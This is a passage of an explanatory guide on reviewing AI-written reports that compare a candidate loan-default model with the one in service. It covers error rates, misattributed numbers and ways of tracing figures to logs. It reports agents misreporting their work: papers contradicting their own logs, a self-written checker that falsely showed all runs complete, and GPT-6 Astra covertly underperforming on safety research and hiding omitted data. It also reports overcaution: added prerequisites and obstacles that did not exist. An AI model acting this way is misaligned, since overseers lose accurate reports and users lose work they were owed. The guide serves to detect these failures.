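# Human review of AI-generated model results before they are relied on

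## AI-written model reports and the decisions that rest on them

A predictive model is a computer program that uses recorded data to estimate something not yet known. Banks use such models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and phone companies use them to predict which customers are about to leave. Organisations replace these models fairly often because conditions change after a model is built. Before a replacement, somebody usually writes a report on how the new model compared with the old one in tests and whether to switch. Data scientists used to do this work. Now an AI assistant, a language-model system that writes and runs analysis code, can build the model, test it and write the report, and a person then has to decide how much of the report to believe.

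In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which uses "model risk" to mean the potential financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. Under this advisory guidance, a bank generally validates a model before first using it. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it covers a model that predicts loan defaults but not the AI assistant that built the model and wrote it up. Banks have to work out their own controls for the assistant.

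### Building a model and comparing it with the one in service

Suppose a lender keeps a table of past loans, with one row per loan. A *feature* is an input variable that the model uses, usually a column in such a table, for example the borrower's income. Another column, the label, records how the loan ended. During training, the program adjusts its internal numbers until its estimates fit the labels. A good fit is weak evidence that the model will do well on new loans, because a flexible enough program can more or less memorise the old ones. The builder therefore keeps part of the data, the *test set*, out of training and uses it to check the finished model.

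For each loan, the trained model usually produces a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance of default. The *decision threshold* is the value at which the prediction changes from "will repay" to "will default". A person chooses this value rather than the model learning it in training, as Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* points out. The *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), from the US deposit insurer, the FDIC, says that each bank sets its cut-off according to how much risk it is willing to take, so two banks using the same model could reject different applicants.

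Two more terms matter mainly to whoever checks the work later. A *random seed* is a number that fixes a program's random choices, such as which loans land in the test set, so that somebody else can repeat the run. A *log* is a program's record of what it did during a run. Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to operating such models, describes records that include the code version, the start and end times, the settings, the location of the prepared data and the resulting metrics. Many AI systems leave fewer records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined what 24 working research systems had made public and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the seeds or execution traces needed to repeat a run. Those are research systems, and a bank may keep better records in-house. Still, a reviewer who has the code but no log cannot tell whether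 anyone ran it to produce the reported number.

Somebody has to compare the new model, the *candidate*, with the *incumbent*, the model now in service. Google Cloud advises computing the same metrics for both on a test dataset and promoting the candidate only if it does better. Its guide also recommends checking separate segments of the data, because a model that predicts customer departures better overall may still do much worse in some regions than in others. Google's training course *Production ML systems* adds a fixed minimum standard, because each new version can be only slightly worse than the last and still pass the comparison, leaving the organisation with a bad model after many versions.

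The results go into a *scorecard*, the table of metrics and checks that people use to compare the candidate with the incumbent. Weather forecasters at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) also publish scorecards, which compare a new version's scores with the previous version's. Each cell holds a symbol that shows whether the new version is better or worse and how sure the forecasters are. In one legend, a solid upward triangle means that the new version is better with 99.7% confidence.

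Lenders also use "scorecard" to mean a credit model that gives each applicant a number of points. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) builds a small artificial one as a test bed. The model converts a single feature, credit utilisation (the share of available credit the applicant is using), into a chance of default and then into a score, and it approves anyone who scores 550 or more. A scorecard in this sense is the kind of model under review. From here on, "scorecard" means the comparison table.

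The scorecard informs the *promotion decision*, which is whether to move a candidate into service or to its next stage of use. The next stage is often limited, such as a trial on a small share of live cases.

### What the AI assistant now does

In *Agentic AI Systems Applied to tasks in Financial Services*, Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan (2025) gave each step of this work to a separate agent, an AI assistant that works through many steps alone. The researchers, who worked at the card company Discover Financial Services, tried the system on card fraud, card approval and portfolio credit risk. One agent split the data into training and test sets, another explored it, and a third prepared the features by filling gaps, rescaling numbers and turning categories into codes. Further agents chose and trained the model, computed five metrics on the test set and wrote the documentation. A "judge" agent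 reviewed the others' work and sent recommendations to a human expert, who assigned the tasks and stepped in when an agent could not fix its own mistake. The underlying language models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3, are now very old, so the paper is better evidence of how the work can be divided than of how well current assistants do it.

The scale has changed a good deal since. In NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding* (2026), Chris Deotte describes guiding three AI agents through a public contest to predict which telecom customers would leave. The agents explored the data, built simple baseline models, engineered features and combined the results. They wrote more than 600,000 lines of code and ran 850 experiments, and the winning entry stacked 150 of the resulting models. Nobody reads that much code before a deadline. A contest doesn't require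 it, because the organisers hold back the answers and do the final scoring themselves. Inside a company, the assistant that built the model may well also choose the test, run it and write up the result, and the decision to promote the model then rests on that write-up.

Recommending promotion may be the step for which these systems are least equipped. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) mapped 45 systems onto the stages of a data science project. Most of the systems concentrated on exploring data and building models, and neglected understanding the business problem, deploying the model and monitoring it in service. More than 90% had no explicit trust or safety mechanism. General-purpose agents have improved a lot since the survey, but whether to promote a model depends heavily on what the lender wants from it and what will happen once it is live, and an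 assistant has only the information about these that people have given it.

### Three kinds of error, and why the code keeps running

A program stops when it meets an instruction it cannot carry out, but it has no general way of detecting a wrong answer. A *silent error* is a wrong result from code that ran without any sign of failure. Ahmadi Achachlouei's artificial credit model contains an example. In one version, a single weight is +0.7 where it should be −0.4. For an applicant with utilisation of 0.9, this lowers the estimated chance of default from about 16% to about 7% and raises the score from 536 to 561, which turns a refusal into an approval. A fixed set of 40 test inputs exposed the fault, with the faulty version failing on 10 of them.

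*Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026) argues that an agent may catch such errors itself if it inspects each intermediate result before choosing its next step, but this is far from guaranteed. *Fail Loudly* (2026) audits DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its own work. In 405 of the 580 runs that scored zero, DS-STAR returned a normal-looking wrong result without reporting a failure.

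Silent errors in code are an old problem, and software testing exists to find them. A report also contains prose, where three kinds of error can occur even when every calculation is correct.

A *hallucinated feature* is a feature that a report names or relies on but that is not in the data or has a different meaning there. For example, a report on why phone customers leave might list "customer_mood_score" as important when the table has no such column. Code that used the missing column would probably crash, but the list of important features in a report is prose, and an assistant can write it from general knowledge of what usually matters in the field. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) tested something close to this in credit risk by comparing language models' rankings of important features with rankings computed from the fitted credit models. When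 the language models were not given the computed rankings, the two agreed only partly. The danger is that an invented list will look sensible because its features do predict default in other data. A hallucinated feature can also get into the code if the script creates the missing column, fills it with a placeholder value and continues running.

A *misread metric* is a correctly computed number that someone takes to measure something it does not. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that reports total revenue when the decision depends on revenue per customer. Recalculating the total would not reveal the mistake, since it would return the same figure. The mistake is that the number doesn't answer the question, and programs can't check for this when the question is in somebody's head or in an email, as it usually is.

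An *overconfident conclusion* is stated more firmly or more broadly than the results support, such as "works for all customers" after a test in one city. The materials that Ahmadi Achachlouei prepared include a developer's note that the model's calibration is acceptable, meaning that predicted default rates match actual ones closely enough. But in one segment of borrowers, the model predicted 20 defaults and 45 happened. Overconfidence can also come from what a report leaves out. Ding and colleagues warn of claims that rest on a weak baseline or on a result picked afterwards from many attempts, and an assistant that can run 850 experiments can produce many results to pick from. Software can check that a table has the right number of rows, but not whether the results justify words like "clearly" and "all".

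All three involve a gap between what the computer did and what the prose claims. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* describes a very plain case, in which a query included trial accounts but came with a written explanation that they had been excluded. *DSAEval* (2026), a benchmark of data science agents, found cases in which the code the agent had executed did not support the final report. The three kinds overlap a little, and one bad sentence can easily contain two of them, but they are worth separating because a reviewer settles each with different evidence. The reviewer needs the data table for a disputed feature, the metric's definition and the decision at hand for a disputed metric, and the whole set of results, including any missing from the report, for a disputed conclusion.

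### A loan-default model: an invented example

The lender, the loans and the figures in this example are all invented. The lender uses a model to estimate, when a person applies for a loan, how likely that person is to default. It asks an AI assistant to build a replacement for the model now in service. The assistant trains a candidate, tests it on 10,000 past loans, of which 300 ended in default, and writes a report with this scorecard:

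| Metric | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of predictions that were right) | 94.0% | 97.3% |
| AUC (a ranking score; higher is better) | 0.880 | 0.887 |

Below the table, the assistant lists "employment_stability_index" and "collection_calls_90d" as the candidate's top features. It calls the candidate "clearly superior" to the incumbent and recommends promotion. The code finished without an error message, and the report includes a folder of logs and output files.

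A manager with ten minutes to spare would probably approve this. Both numbers went up, one by more than three percentage points, and the features sound like things a lender should care about.

How closely a reviewer should check a report depends partly on how often AI-written analyses are wrong, so the reviewer needs some idea of that before starting. The first check is to trace each number in the scorecard to the run that produced it. There is no point discussing what a number means if it is a *misattributed number*, one that exists in the output files but belongs to a different experiment, metric or run. The reviewer then checks whether the two named features exist, whether they mean what their names suggest, and whether the data behind them is sound. After that, it is worth asking what accuracy and AUC measure for this lender and these loans, and then whether "clearly superior" follows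 from the results. Someone also has to decide who should do the checking and how independent of the model's builders that person should be. The last step is to decide whether to promote the model and to record that decision in writing.

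## How often AI-written analyses are wrong

Reviewers would most like to know what share of AI-written promotion reports contain a serious mistake, but the published evidence covers only related work, such as research papers, data science questions and a personal assistant's daily summaries. Error rates in that work range from a fraction of one percent to 100%, depending on the agent, the task and what the researchers counted as an error. Reviewers can therefore learn more from this evidence about which errors to expect than about how many.

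### 135 papers by nine agents

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine AI agents write research papers on fifteen open problems in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, supplied the problems. Each problem followed up on one of the scientist's own papers, and to the scientist's knowledge nobody had published an answer. The agents received the original paper with its code and data, and had to submit a new paper with its code and logs. They could search the internet and had no time limit. The test dates from October 2026, so most of the agents are recent.

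The scientists also set conditions for a good submission, which became two checklists. One covers whether the work succeeded scientifically. The other covers integrity, meaning problems that would make a submission untrustworthy whatever its results, such as a result that can't be traced to the logs. The agents had all these conditions in their instructions from the start, but 114 of the 135 submissions failed the integrity check.

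In 90 submissions the paper did not match its own code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the paper described work that the agent had never done. One submission could fail in several ways. Another 23 used held-out data during development, 21 drew misleading comparisons or conclusions, and 15 misreported the results of the baseline, which in a lender's report would be the incumbent model. Only two presented numbers typed directly into the code as if the code had computed them. Invention of that sort seems to be rare, and far more often the paper contradicted a real record.

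The agents differed enormously:

| Agent | Integrity items passed | Papers passing every item | Papers passing at least 90% of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 6 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 4 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Each of the other six | 54.4% to 66.5% | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The other six were Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

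The main count is strict, because a single failed item fails the whole submission. The loan-default report, for example, contains four metric values, two named features, a comparison and a recommendation. If each of these eight items had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, all eight would be right only about 66% of the time. In practice, errors tend to cluster, which would make a fully correct report somewhat more likely. A strict count also treats a slip in a footnote the same as a wrong headline number, although only the headline error is likely to change a promotion decision.

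Under the looser 90% rule, ten more submissions pass and 104 still fail. The stricter rule therefore accounts for a good part of the failures by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the other six agents, which failed at least a third of the items on average, do poorly even under the looser one.

### An AI judge that graded its own model

GPT-6 Astra, the model behind the best-scoring agent, also judged submissions against the checklists. It graded each submission four times, and an item had to pass at least three of the four gradings to count as passed. Lee and colleagues checked how stable the verdicts were on 52 submissions. All four gradings agreed on integrity for 86.5% of them, compared with 69.2% when Claude Opus 5.5 was the judge.

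A judge can be consistent and wrong, so the researchers also asked the scientists to read three anonymous AI-written papers each. The judge agreed with all 41 of their criticisms about whether a paper had met its research goal. When the scientists listed a paper's major weaknesses as a journal reviewer would, the judge agreed with about 83% of the criticisms that its checklists covered. But the researchers didn't ask the scientists specifically about integrity, and none of the papers they read came from GPT-6 Astra. The judge may therefore have been lenient towards its own model, which could have somewhat inflated the lead of 11 papers to 6. A biased judge seems much less likely to explain why six agents scored zero.

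The researchers also read the working logs of 64 submissions and found that in 58 of them, the agent had accepted its own checks too easily. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the script that launched the runs. It then wrote a completion checker that took its list from the script instead of the plan, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though the four omitted experiments had not been launched. A reviewer will face the same problem whenever an assistant reports something like "all validation checks passed" and the assistant wrote the checks.

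A long running time is no reason to trust an analysis either. For a given agent, Lee and colleagues found no meaningful link between how long it worked and how many integrity items it passed.

### Common errors in data analysis, and the ones that persist

Open research problems are a long way from a lender's routine model comparison. The agents in *DSAEval* did more ordinary work, on 641 data science problems that mostly involved tables, and finished each one with a notebook of code and a written report. AI judges scored every run out of ten. The researchers then sorted the judges' criticisms of 8,308 imperfect runs into overlapping categories:

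| What the judges criticised | Share of imperfect runs |
|---|---|
| Missing part of what the task required | 52.1% |
| Interpretation of charts or results | 41.8% |
| Understanding of the data | 39.2% |
| Statistical or other method | 35.3% |
| Preparation of data and features | 29.6% |
| Training, validation or metrics | 19.5% |
| Choice of model architecture | 3.1% |

The figures in the table are not quite error rates, because any score below ten out of ten counted as imperfect and a criticism could be about something minor. The 13 models produced only 8,314 valid outputs in total, so the table includes nearly every run. The order is still informative, because the judges objected to the interpretation of results about twice as often as to training, validation and metrics, whereas many reviewers would look at the code first. On average, the agents scored lowest on prediction and forecasting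 (6.03 out of ten) and on training and tuning models (6.49), the two kinds of task closest to building a loan-default model.

The researchers also found reports that gave accuracy figures, metric scores and model settings that no executed code had produced. Usually something had gone wrong earlier and the finished report hid it. *DSAEval* gives no rate for this, and one of its published examples suggests that counting such cases would be difficult. An agent had forecast power output and reported an average error of 77%, against 2.6% in the reference answer. The AI judge wrote that the agent's code had not produced the reported figures, then wrote in the next sentence that the code had calculated them correctly. The agent had apparently made a poor forecast, not invented the figures. A count based on such criticisms would include the judges' mistakes. The best models in this test, including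 Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also now about a year old.

*Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 models on six types of question about scientific data. GPT-5.4 did best overall on the open-ended version of the benchmark, with 58% correct. It correctly answered 95% of descriptive questions (which ask for a summary of the measurements), 67% of inferential questions (which ask whether a sample supports a broader claim), and only 35% of predictive questions (which ask for an estimate of something unobserved). Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best predictive score, 54%.

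For each wrong answer, the researchers recorded the first of five possible errors. In terms of the loan example, they would look like this:

- **Scope:** the analysis covers approved borrowers when the question was about all applicants.
- **Variable:** it uses the wrong column.
- **Function:** it applies the wrong calculation to the right column.
- **Relationship:** it gets the direction or strength of a link between two variables wrong, for example between income and default.
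- **Conclusion:** the final inference doesn't follow from the analysis before it.

Small, older models chose the wrong variable at rates frequently above 30%. Stronger models made fewer scope and variable errors but still made function and relationship errors. Function errors were most common on predictive questions, occurring in 37.7% of the cases where they were possible. Conclusion errors were rarer, and their highest rate was 10.2%, on inferential questions.

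This pattern may partly reflect how errors were counted. Only the first error in an answer counts, so if a weak model picks the wrong column and later draws a bad conclusion, the bad conclusion isn't counted. Late errors in weak models are therefore undercounted, and strong models may have improved on them more than the figures show. Most of the data was also synthetic, and the models gave each answer in a single structured reply. An agent that can run code and look at the output would probably avoid some of the function errors.

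Even with those reservations, the finding can help a reviewer decide what to check. A wrong or nonexistent column is a likely fault in a weak assistant's analysis. Stronger assistants are more likely to choose the right column, so any error is more likely to be in what they calculated from it. Checking that a column exists takes a minute and is still worth doing, but a reviewer who stops there will probably miss the errors that better assistants still make.

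### How an error message became an industry analysis

Benchmarks test agents on fresh problems and rarely show what happens when an analysis runs on a schedule for weeks and something breaks partway through. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documented 22 failures over eight weeks in one personal-assistant system, which ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent summaries to its owner. The automated indicators looked normal during all 22 failures.

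Most of the 22 failures were ordinary software problems, such as a skipped deployment step or a discarded error message. In four of them, the system turned an error into a plausible false statement. In the clearest case, a malformed character in some scraped text cut a request short and produced an error. A logging function wrote the error message into the same stream as the results, and another script saved the whole stream as data. A language model assigned to find themes in that data then wrote an analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face hosts AI models), which the system delivered to the owner as a routine digest.

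The language model had worked roughly as intended, writing fluently about whatever it received. Something similar could happen at the lender if the script that scores the incumbent times out and leaves an error message where the AUC should be. The assistant may report the missing value, or it may write a smooth paragraph that doesn't mention it. In the second case, a reader could not tell from the paragraph that the value was missing.

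In another of the four cases, the false output came from a simple backup script rather than a language model. After a weekly review failed, the script filled the page with leftover headings and recorded in a status file that the language model had run. The result looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

The system had 4,286 unit tests (small automatic tests of single pieces of code) and 827 further checks, and they kept passing during most of the incidents. In about 70% of cases, a person noticed the problem by reading what the system sent out. This comparison somewhat understates how useful the tests were, because the study left out failures that they caught. But some of the checks were worthless. Wu found that 67 of them had been running an empty piece of code for months, so they always passed. This emerged when someone broke the system on purpose to see whether a new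 check would fail, and the check still passed.

Wu classified the incidents with an AI collaborator, without independent annotators, and doesn't expect the frequencies to hold for other systems. The study also gives no error rate, because it has no count of the jobs that ran correctly. It is useful to a reviewer because it shows how the failures happen. DS-STAR also made silent errors, so such failures are not limited to one person's assistant.

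### Poor work that the agent did not disclose

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, about a case that is harder to describe as an accident than the errors above. Its researchers had noticed that GPT-6 Astra, when working on AI safety research, abandoned solutions that worked, added unnecessary prerequisites and reported obstacles that did not exist. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the findings at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. One project was stuck for days and moved quickly once the researchers switched to a different model.

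OpenAI then ran a controlled test, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The researchers prepared pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one task in each pair looked like safety research and the other like research into making models more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the task looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like capability research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

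Open refusals explain little of this gap, which was still 5 percentage points without them. It was 4.7 points after the researchers also removed the runs in which the model explicitly decided, in its written reasoning, to withhold help. The gap shrank to 0.75 points only when they removed every run that expressed even brief ethical doubt. So poor work was associated with ethical doubt, usually without a stated decision to withhold help.

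For 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests in OpenAI employees' everyday use, the model's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user. These are probably minimum figures, because explicit decisions seldom appeared in the controlled test.

IT之家 describes two such cases. In one, the model left part of the requested data out of an export and decided not to mention this in its summary. In the other, it filtered some test samples out of a safety evaluation without clearly explaining why. If an assistant filtered the lender's 10,000 test loans this way, every figure in the scorecard could change and still match the output files exactly.

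OpenAI found no evidence that the model was trying to hide its abilities or obstruct safety research as part of a plan. Its simplest explanation is that the model was too cautious. Consistent with this, adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. The gap also grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for scored results, but OpenAI has not established the exact cause.

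None of this shows that GPT-6 Astra holds back on credit models. Lending decisions can raise ethical doubts, for instance about fairness to applicants, but OpenAI did not test whether such doubts affect the model's work. Even so, when an assistant reports that something could not be done, or produces surprisingly thin work, the reviewer can give the same task to a different model and compare the results.

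### From published rates to one report

None of these figures can be taken as the chance that a particular report is wrong, because the report's task may be easier or harder than the ones tested. Comparing two loan models on a fixed test set is much easier than solving an open problem in plasma physics, so a lender should probably expect fewer failures than Lee and colleagues found. On the other hand, benchmarks leave out some difficulties that working analysts face. *DSAEval* rejected 1,780 of 2,421 candidate problems, for reasons that included unclear questions and data that would not load.

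Better models make fewer errors on the whole. Claude Opus 5 passed 59.5% of the integrity items in the test by Lee and colleagues, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90.4%. But a model can get better at doing the work without getting better at reporting it honestly. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which completed complex tasks better than its predecessor but was less reliable in explaining what it had done, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI's safety documentation for the next release, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by Mowshowitz (thezvi), states that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work, which is worse for anyone who depends on the write-up.

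A failure rate for one agent also doesn't carry over to other agents, or even to the same agent on other work. GPT-6 Astra had by far the best integrity record on the fifteen research problems, but it quietly did less on safety research. The samples are small, too. GPT-6 Astra failed on 4 of 15 papers, and if those papers were independent draws from a large pool of similar tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate would be about 8% to 55%.

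A lender can get a more relevant figure by recording what its own reviewers find in each report, but this takes time. After ten reports in a row without a serious error, the failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the same confidence level. That figure also assumes the reviewers would have noticed any serious errors, and the lender has to restart the count when it changes the assistant.

So the reviewer of the loan-default report has no sound basis for saying that it is 10% or 50% likely to be wrong. The reviewer has a better basis for starting with the four numbers in the scorecard. Reported numbers contradicted the agent's own records in 85 of the 135 research papers, and somebody can check all four numbers against the logs and output files that the lender's assistant supplied.

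## Tracing each reported number to the run that produced it

The reviewer should check whether the assistant's folder of logs and output files is complete before comparing any number with it, because nobody can trace a number to a run that left no record.

### What the reviewer needs to receive

Economics journals faced this problem before AI assistants existed, and their rules also work well for AI-generated results. The AEA Data Editor's *Preparing your files for verification*, written for authors in the American Economic Association's journals, requires the source of each dataset and all the code, from reading the raw data to producing the tables. Running the code must reproduce every table, figure and number in the text, and nobody should have to enter values by hand. ZBW's *The README File* (2026) calls for a table showing which script, and ideally which line of code, produces each number.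 The World Bank's *README Template for Reproducibility Packages* adds the name of the output file.

Those rules cover results that reached the final paper. An AI assistant can also leave behind dozens of runs that did not, and a reported number may come from one of them. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, say that an agent's records should show, among other things, what the agent discarded. Their paper proposes a record format and does not test it, but a lender would still have good reason to ask what was discarded.

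For the loan-default model, the reviewer should therefore have:

- the code that actually ran, with its version
- the exact version of the data, including which 10,000 loans formed the test set
- both models as saved files, with their prediction for each test loan
- the result files
- the logs
- a list of every run, including failed and discarded ones

An assistant that keeps its own logs can leave things out of them. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which separate software records every command and tool call in a folder that the agent can read but not change. A program then compares this record with the agent's own account, which would expose an agent that reported writing to one file but wrote to another. Few lenders will have such a system, but a reviewer can at least ask whether the assistant was able to edit its logs.

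### How much the logs and code reveal

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much a checker misses when it has only the finished paper. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 projects by two AI systems that carry out research and write it up, half with the fault and half without. The faults were unsuitable benchmark datasets, data leakage (using information from the test data in training), misuse of metrics, and reporting only the results that looked best on the test data. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged every project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

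In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the paper alone and the second is for all three:

| Fault | Correct verdicts | Faulty projects flagged | Sound projects flagged | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmark | 57.5% → 72.5% | 67% → 87% | 52% → 42% | 0.61 → 0.76 |
| Data leakage | 45.5% → 80.0% | 47% → 83% | 56% → 22% | 0.46 → 0.81 |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% → 73.5% | 42% → 76% | 44% → 29% | 0.45 → 0.74 |
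| Selective reporting | 53.5% → 70.0% | 32% → 67% | 25% → 27% | 0.41 → 0.69 |

The F1 score combines the share of faulty projects that the model flagged with the share of its flags that were right. The first column, the share of all verdicts that were correct, is easier to interpret. Half the projects had the fault, so tossing a coin would give 50%. The model got 51.4% working from the paper alone and 74% with the logs and code.

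A stronger model or a human expert might learn more from the paper alone. But no reader can find discarded runs in a paper that doesn't mention them, so the gap is unlikely to close entirely.

A more serious reservation is that the researchers planted some of the faults themselves, including cases of data leakage, and edited the logs to match. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Even when the model had all the materials, it also flagged 30% of the sound projects, so a flag from such a checker needs investigation before it counts as a finding.

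### Real numbers from the wrong place

Once the folder is complete, the reviewer can start checking the numbers, which the assistant may have made up. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined how often AI agents made up numbers in the 135 papers they wrote for *Into the Unknown*.

They labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions by hand, looking for each one in the agent's files. They traced 158 to a result that matched what the paper described. Another 45 were settings or extraction errors, not results. The other 53 were unsupported: 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric, run or statistic, and six were not in the files at all. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that an automatic checker had approved. After weighting to correct for this, 81% of unsupported numbers were in the files but belonged to a different experiment,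 metric, run or statistic.

The wrong-source numbers followed a few patterns. The last column gives an invented equivalent for a loan report:

| What the paper reported | What the number was | Loan equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 | A standard deviation from another run | The spread of a set of scores, given as their average |
| A score of 0.9992 for the new method | The baseline's score | The incumbent's AUC, given as the candidate's |
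| An average over three seeds | The result from one seed | One run's AUC, given as the average of three |
| An error of 0.144 for one version of a model | The error of a different version | A discarded candidate's AUC |
| A cost multiplier of 1.57 | A running time of 1.57 seconds | A running time, given as a ratio |
| A result of 0.1000 | A configuration setting | A training setting, given as an error rate |

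Some of the six missing numbers came from earlier literature, and the agents had apparently calculated others while writing and never saved them. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a clear case of the second kind. An agent reported that removing half the connections from a small neural network cut its energy use to about 596 picojoules. The results file listed 1,191.4 for that network, the same as before the removal. The agent had halved the figure in its prose, based on an assumption that its own calculation contradicted.

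The labels are reasonably reliable. Two annotators, both from the research team, independently labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed on 94% of them. When the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers, a quarter of the labels changed, all towards "wrong source". The original labels may therefore have slightly favoured the agents.

### Why searching for the number fails

A reviewer who only searches the folder for a reported number, such as "0.887", can miss most unsupported numbers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this method, it accepted between 87% and 95% of them. Result files can contain thousands of values, so almost any plausible number appears somewhere in them. When the researchers slightly altered reported numbers to make them certainly wrong, 88% of the altered numbers also matched something in the files.

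That last figure suggests that misattribution, though probably common, could account for less than 81% of the unsupported numbers. If nearly any plausible value turns up in the files, a number that an agent invented would often match a real entry by accident and could be labeled "wrong source". The running time and the configuration setting in the table may well be such accidents. The baseline's score and the single seed look much more like real misattribution, because the matching entry is so close in meaning to what the paper described.

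### How an automatic checker traces a number

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also built a checker that tests whether a number belongs to the result described. It follows fixed rules and uses no language model. It covers numbers with at least two significant digits and searches only program output files, because finding a number in the agent's notes or the paper doesn't show that an experiment produced it.

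1. **Match the value.** The checker finds every entry that rounds to the reported number. For an AUC of 0.887, this means any entry between 0.8865 and 0.8875. It also matches percentages with fractions, so 8.04% matches 0.0804. It then sets aside bulk data such as long lists of raw values.

2. **Compare the context.** Let C be the set of meaningful words around the number in the paper, and E the set of words in the entry's label, line and file path. The score is

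   s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

The numerator counts the words that the two sets share, and the denominator lowers the score of long, generic contexts that overlap with everything. Suppose C has nine words and E has six. If they share four, there are 11 different words and the score is 4 / (√11 × √9), or about 0.40. If they share only one, the score is about 0.09. The best-scoring entry must reach 0.12.

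3. **Try false values.** The checker repeats the search with ten decoys, made by moving the number up and down by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units in its last decimal place. For 0.4583 the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The real number must score higher than all of them. Otherwise the match could easily be a coincidence in a file full of similar values.

A number that passes every step is "certified". One whose value is in the files but fails the second or third step is "unattributed", and one with no usable match is "untraced".

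One paper in the study reported an entropy, a measure from quantum physics, of 0.8749 bits. Two entries matched, and the better one was labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits" with the value 0.87487. It scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for a particular encoder. That value matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, just under the threshold, so the checker left the number unattributed. The human annotators agreed in both cases, labelling the first number traceable and the second wrong-source.

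### Why "not verified" does not mean "false"

The checker certified 85 of the labelled results, and the annotators had traced 78 of those, which gives a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). On submissions the researchers had set aside for a final test, it was correct on 27 of 29. Its recall is much lower. In that test, it certified only about a third of the numbers a person could trace.

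In the final test, the annotators had traced 19 of the 31 numbers the checker did not certify, so most of the uncertified numbers were fine. The researchers also examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed during development. For 13 of them, it had found the right entry but the score fell just short, typically because the sentence contained several numbers and the extra words reduced the overlap. For 18, another entry scored higher, and for the remaining six, the decoys did as well as the real value. None of these causes depends on whether the number is correct. A lender that rejected reports over uncertified numbers would mostly be rejecting them because of crowded sentences and vague file labels.

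The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the labelling guide, the passage from the paper and the three best-matching entries. It recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, more than the rule-based checker did, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, all from the wrong source, while the checker accepted seven. Combining the two worked better. Among numbers not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 that both accepted were traceable. A lender could use the rule-based checker to approve the numbers it can, a language model to sort the rest, and a person to review any that matter to the decision.

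GPT-6 Astra gave all the verdicts on whole papers. To test them, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions. The two judges agreed on whether 22 of them passed the integrity check. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 of the 30 and GPT-6 Astra passed six, so the finding that 114 of 135 papers failed depends partly on the choice of judge. The researchers did not settle which judge was more accurate. Both judges found the fewest failures in papers by OpenAI's agents, which makes it less likely that GPT-6 Astra's good record came only from grading itself.

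### Tracing the scorecard by hand

The lender has only four numbers, so a person can trace them without special software. In longer reports, the reviewer has to choose which numbers to trace. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, advise concentrating on the claims that determine what people accept or deploy. For a promotion decision, those are the metrics on which candidate and incumbent differ, followed by any number that a policy uses as a minimum standard. The incumbent's figures deserve the same care as the candidate's, because understating the incumbent's score favors the candidate as much as overstating the candidate's own score.

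For each number, the reviewer starts from the run and works towards the report. That means finding the run that tested the named model on the named data, opening its result file and reading off the value. Starting from the number and searching for a match invites the error described above. A tracing sheet for the invented example could look like this:
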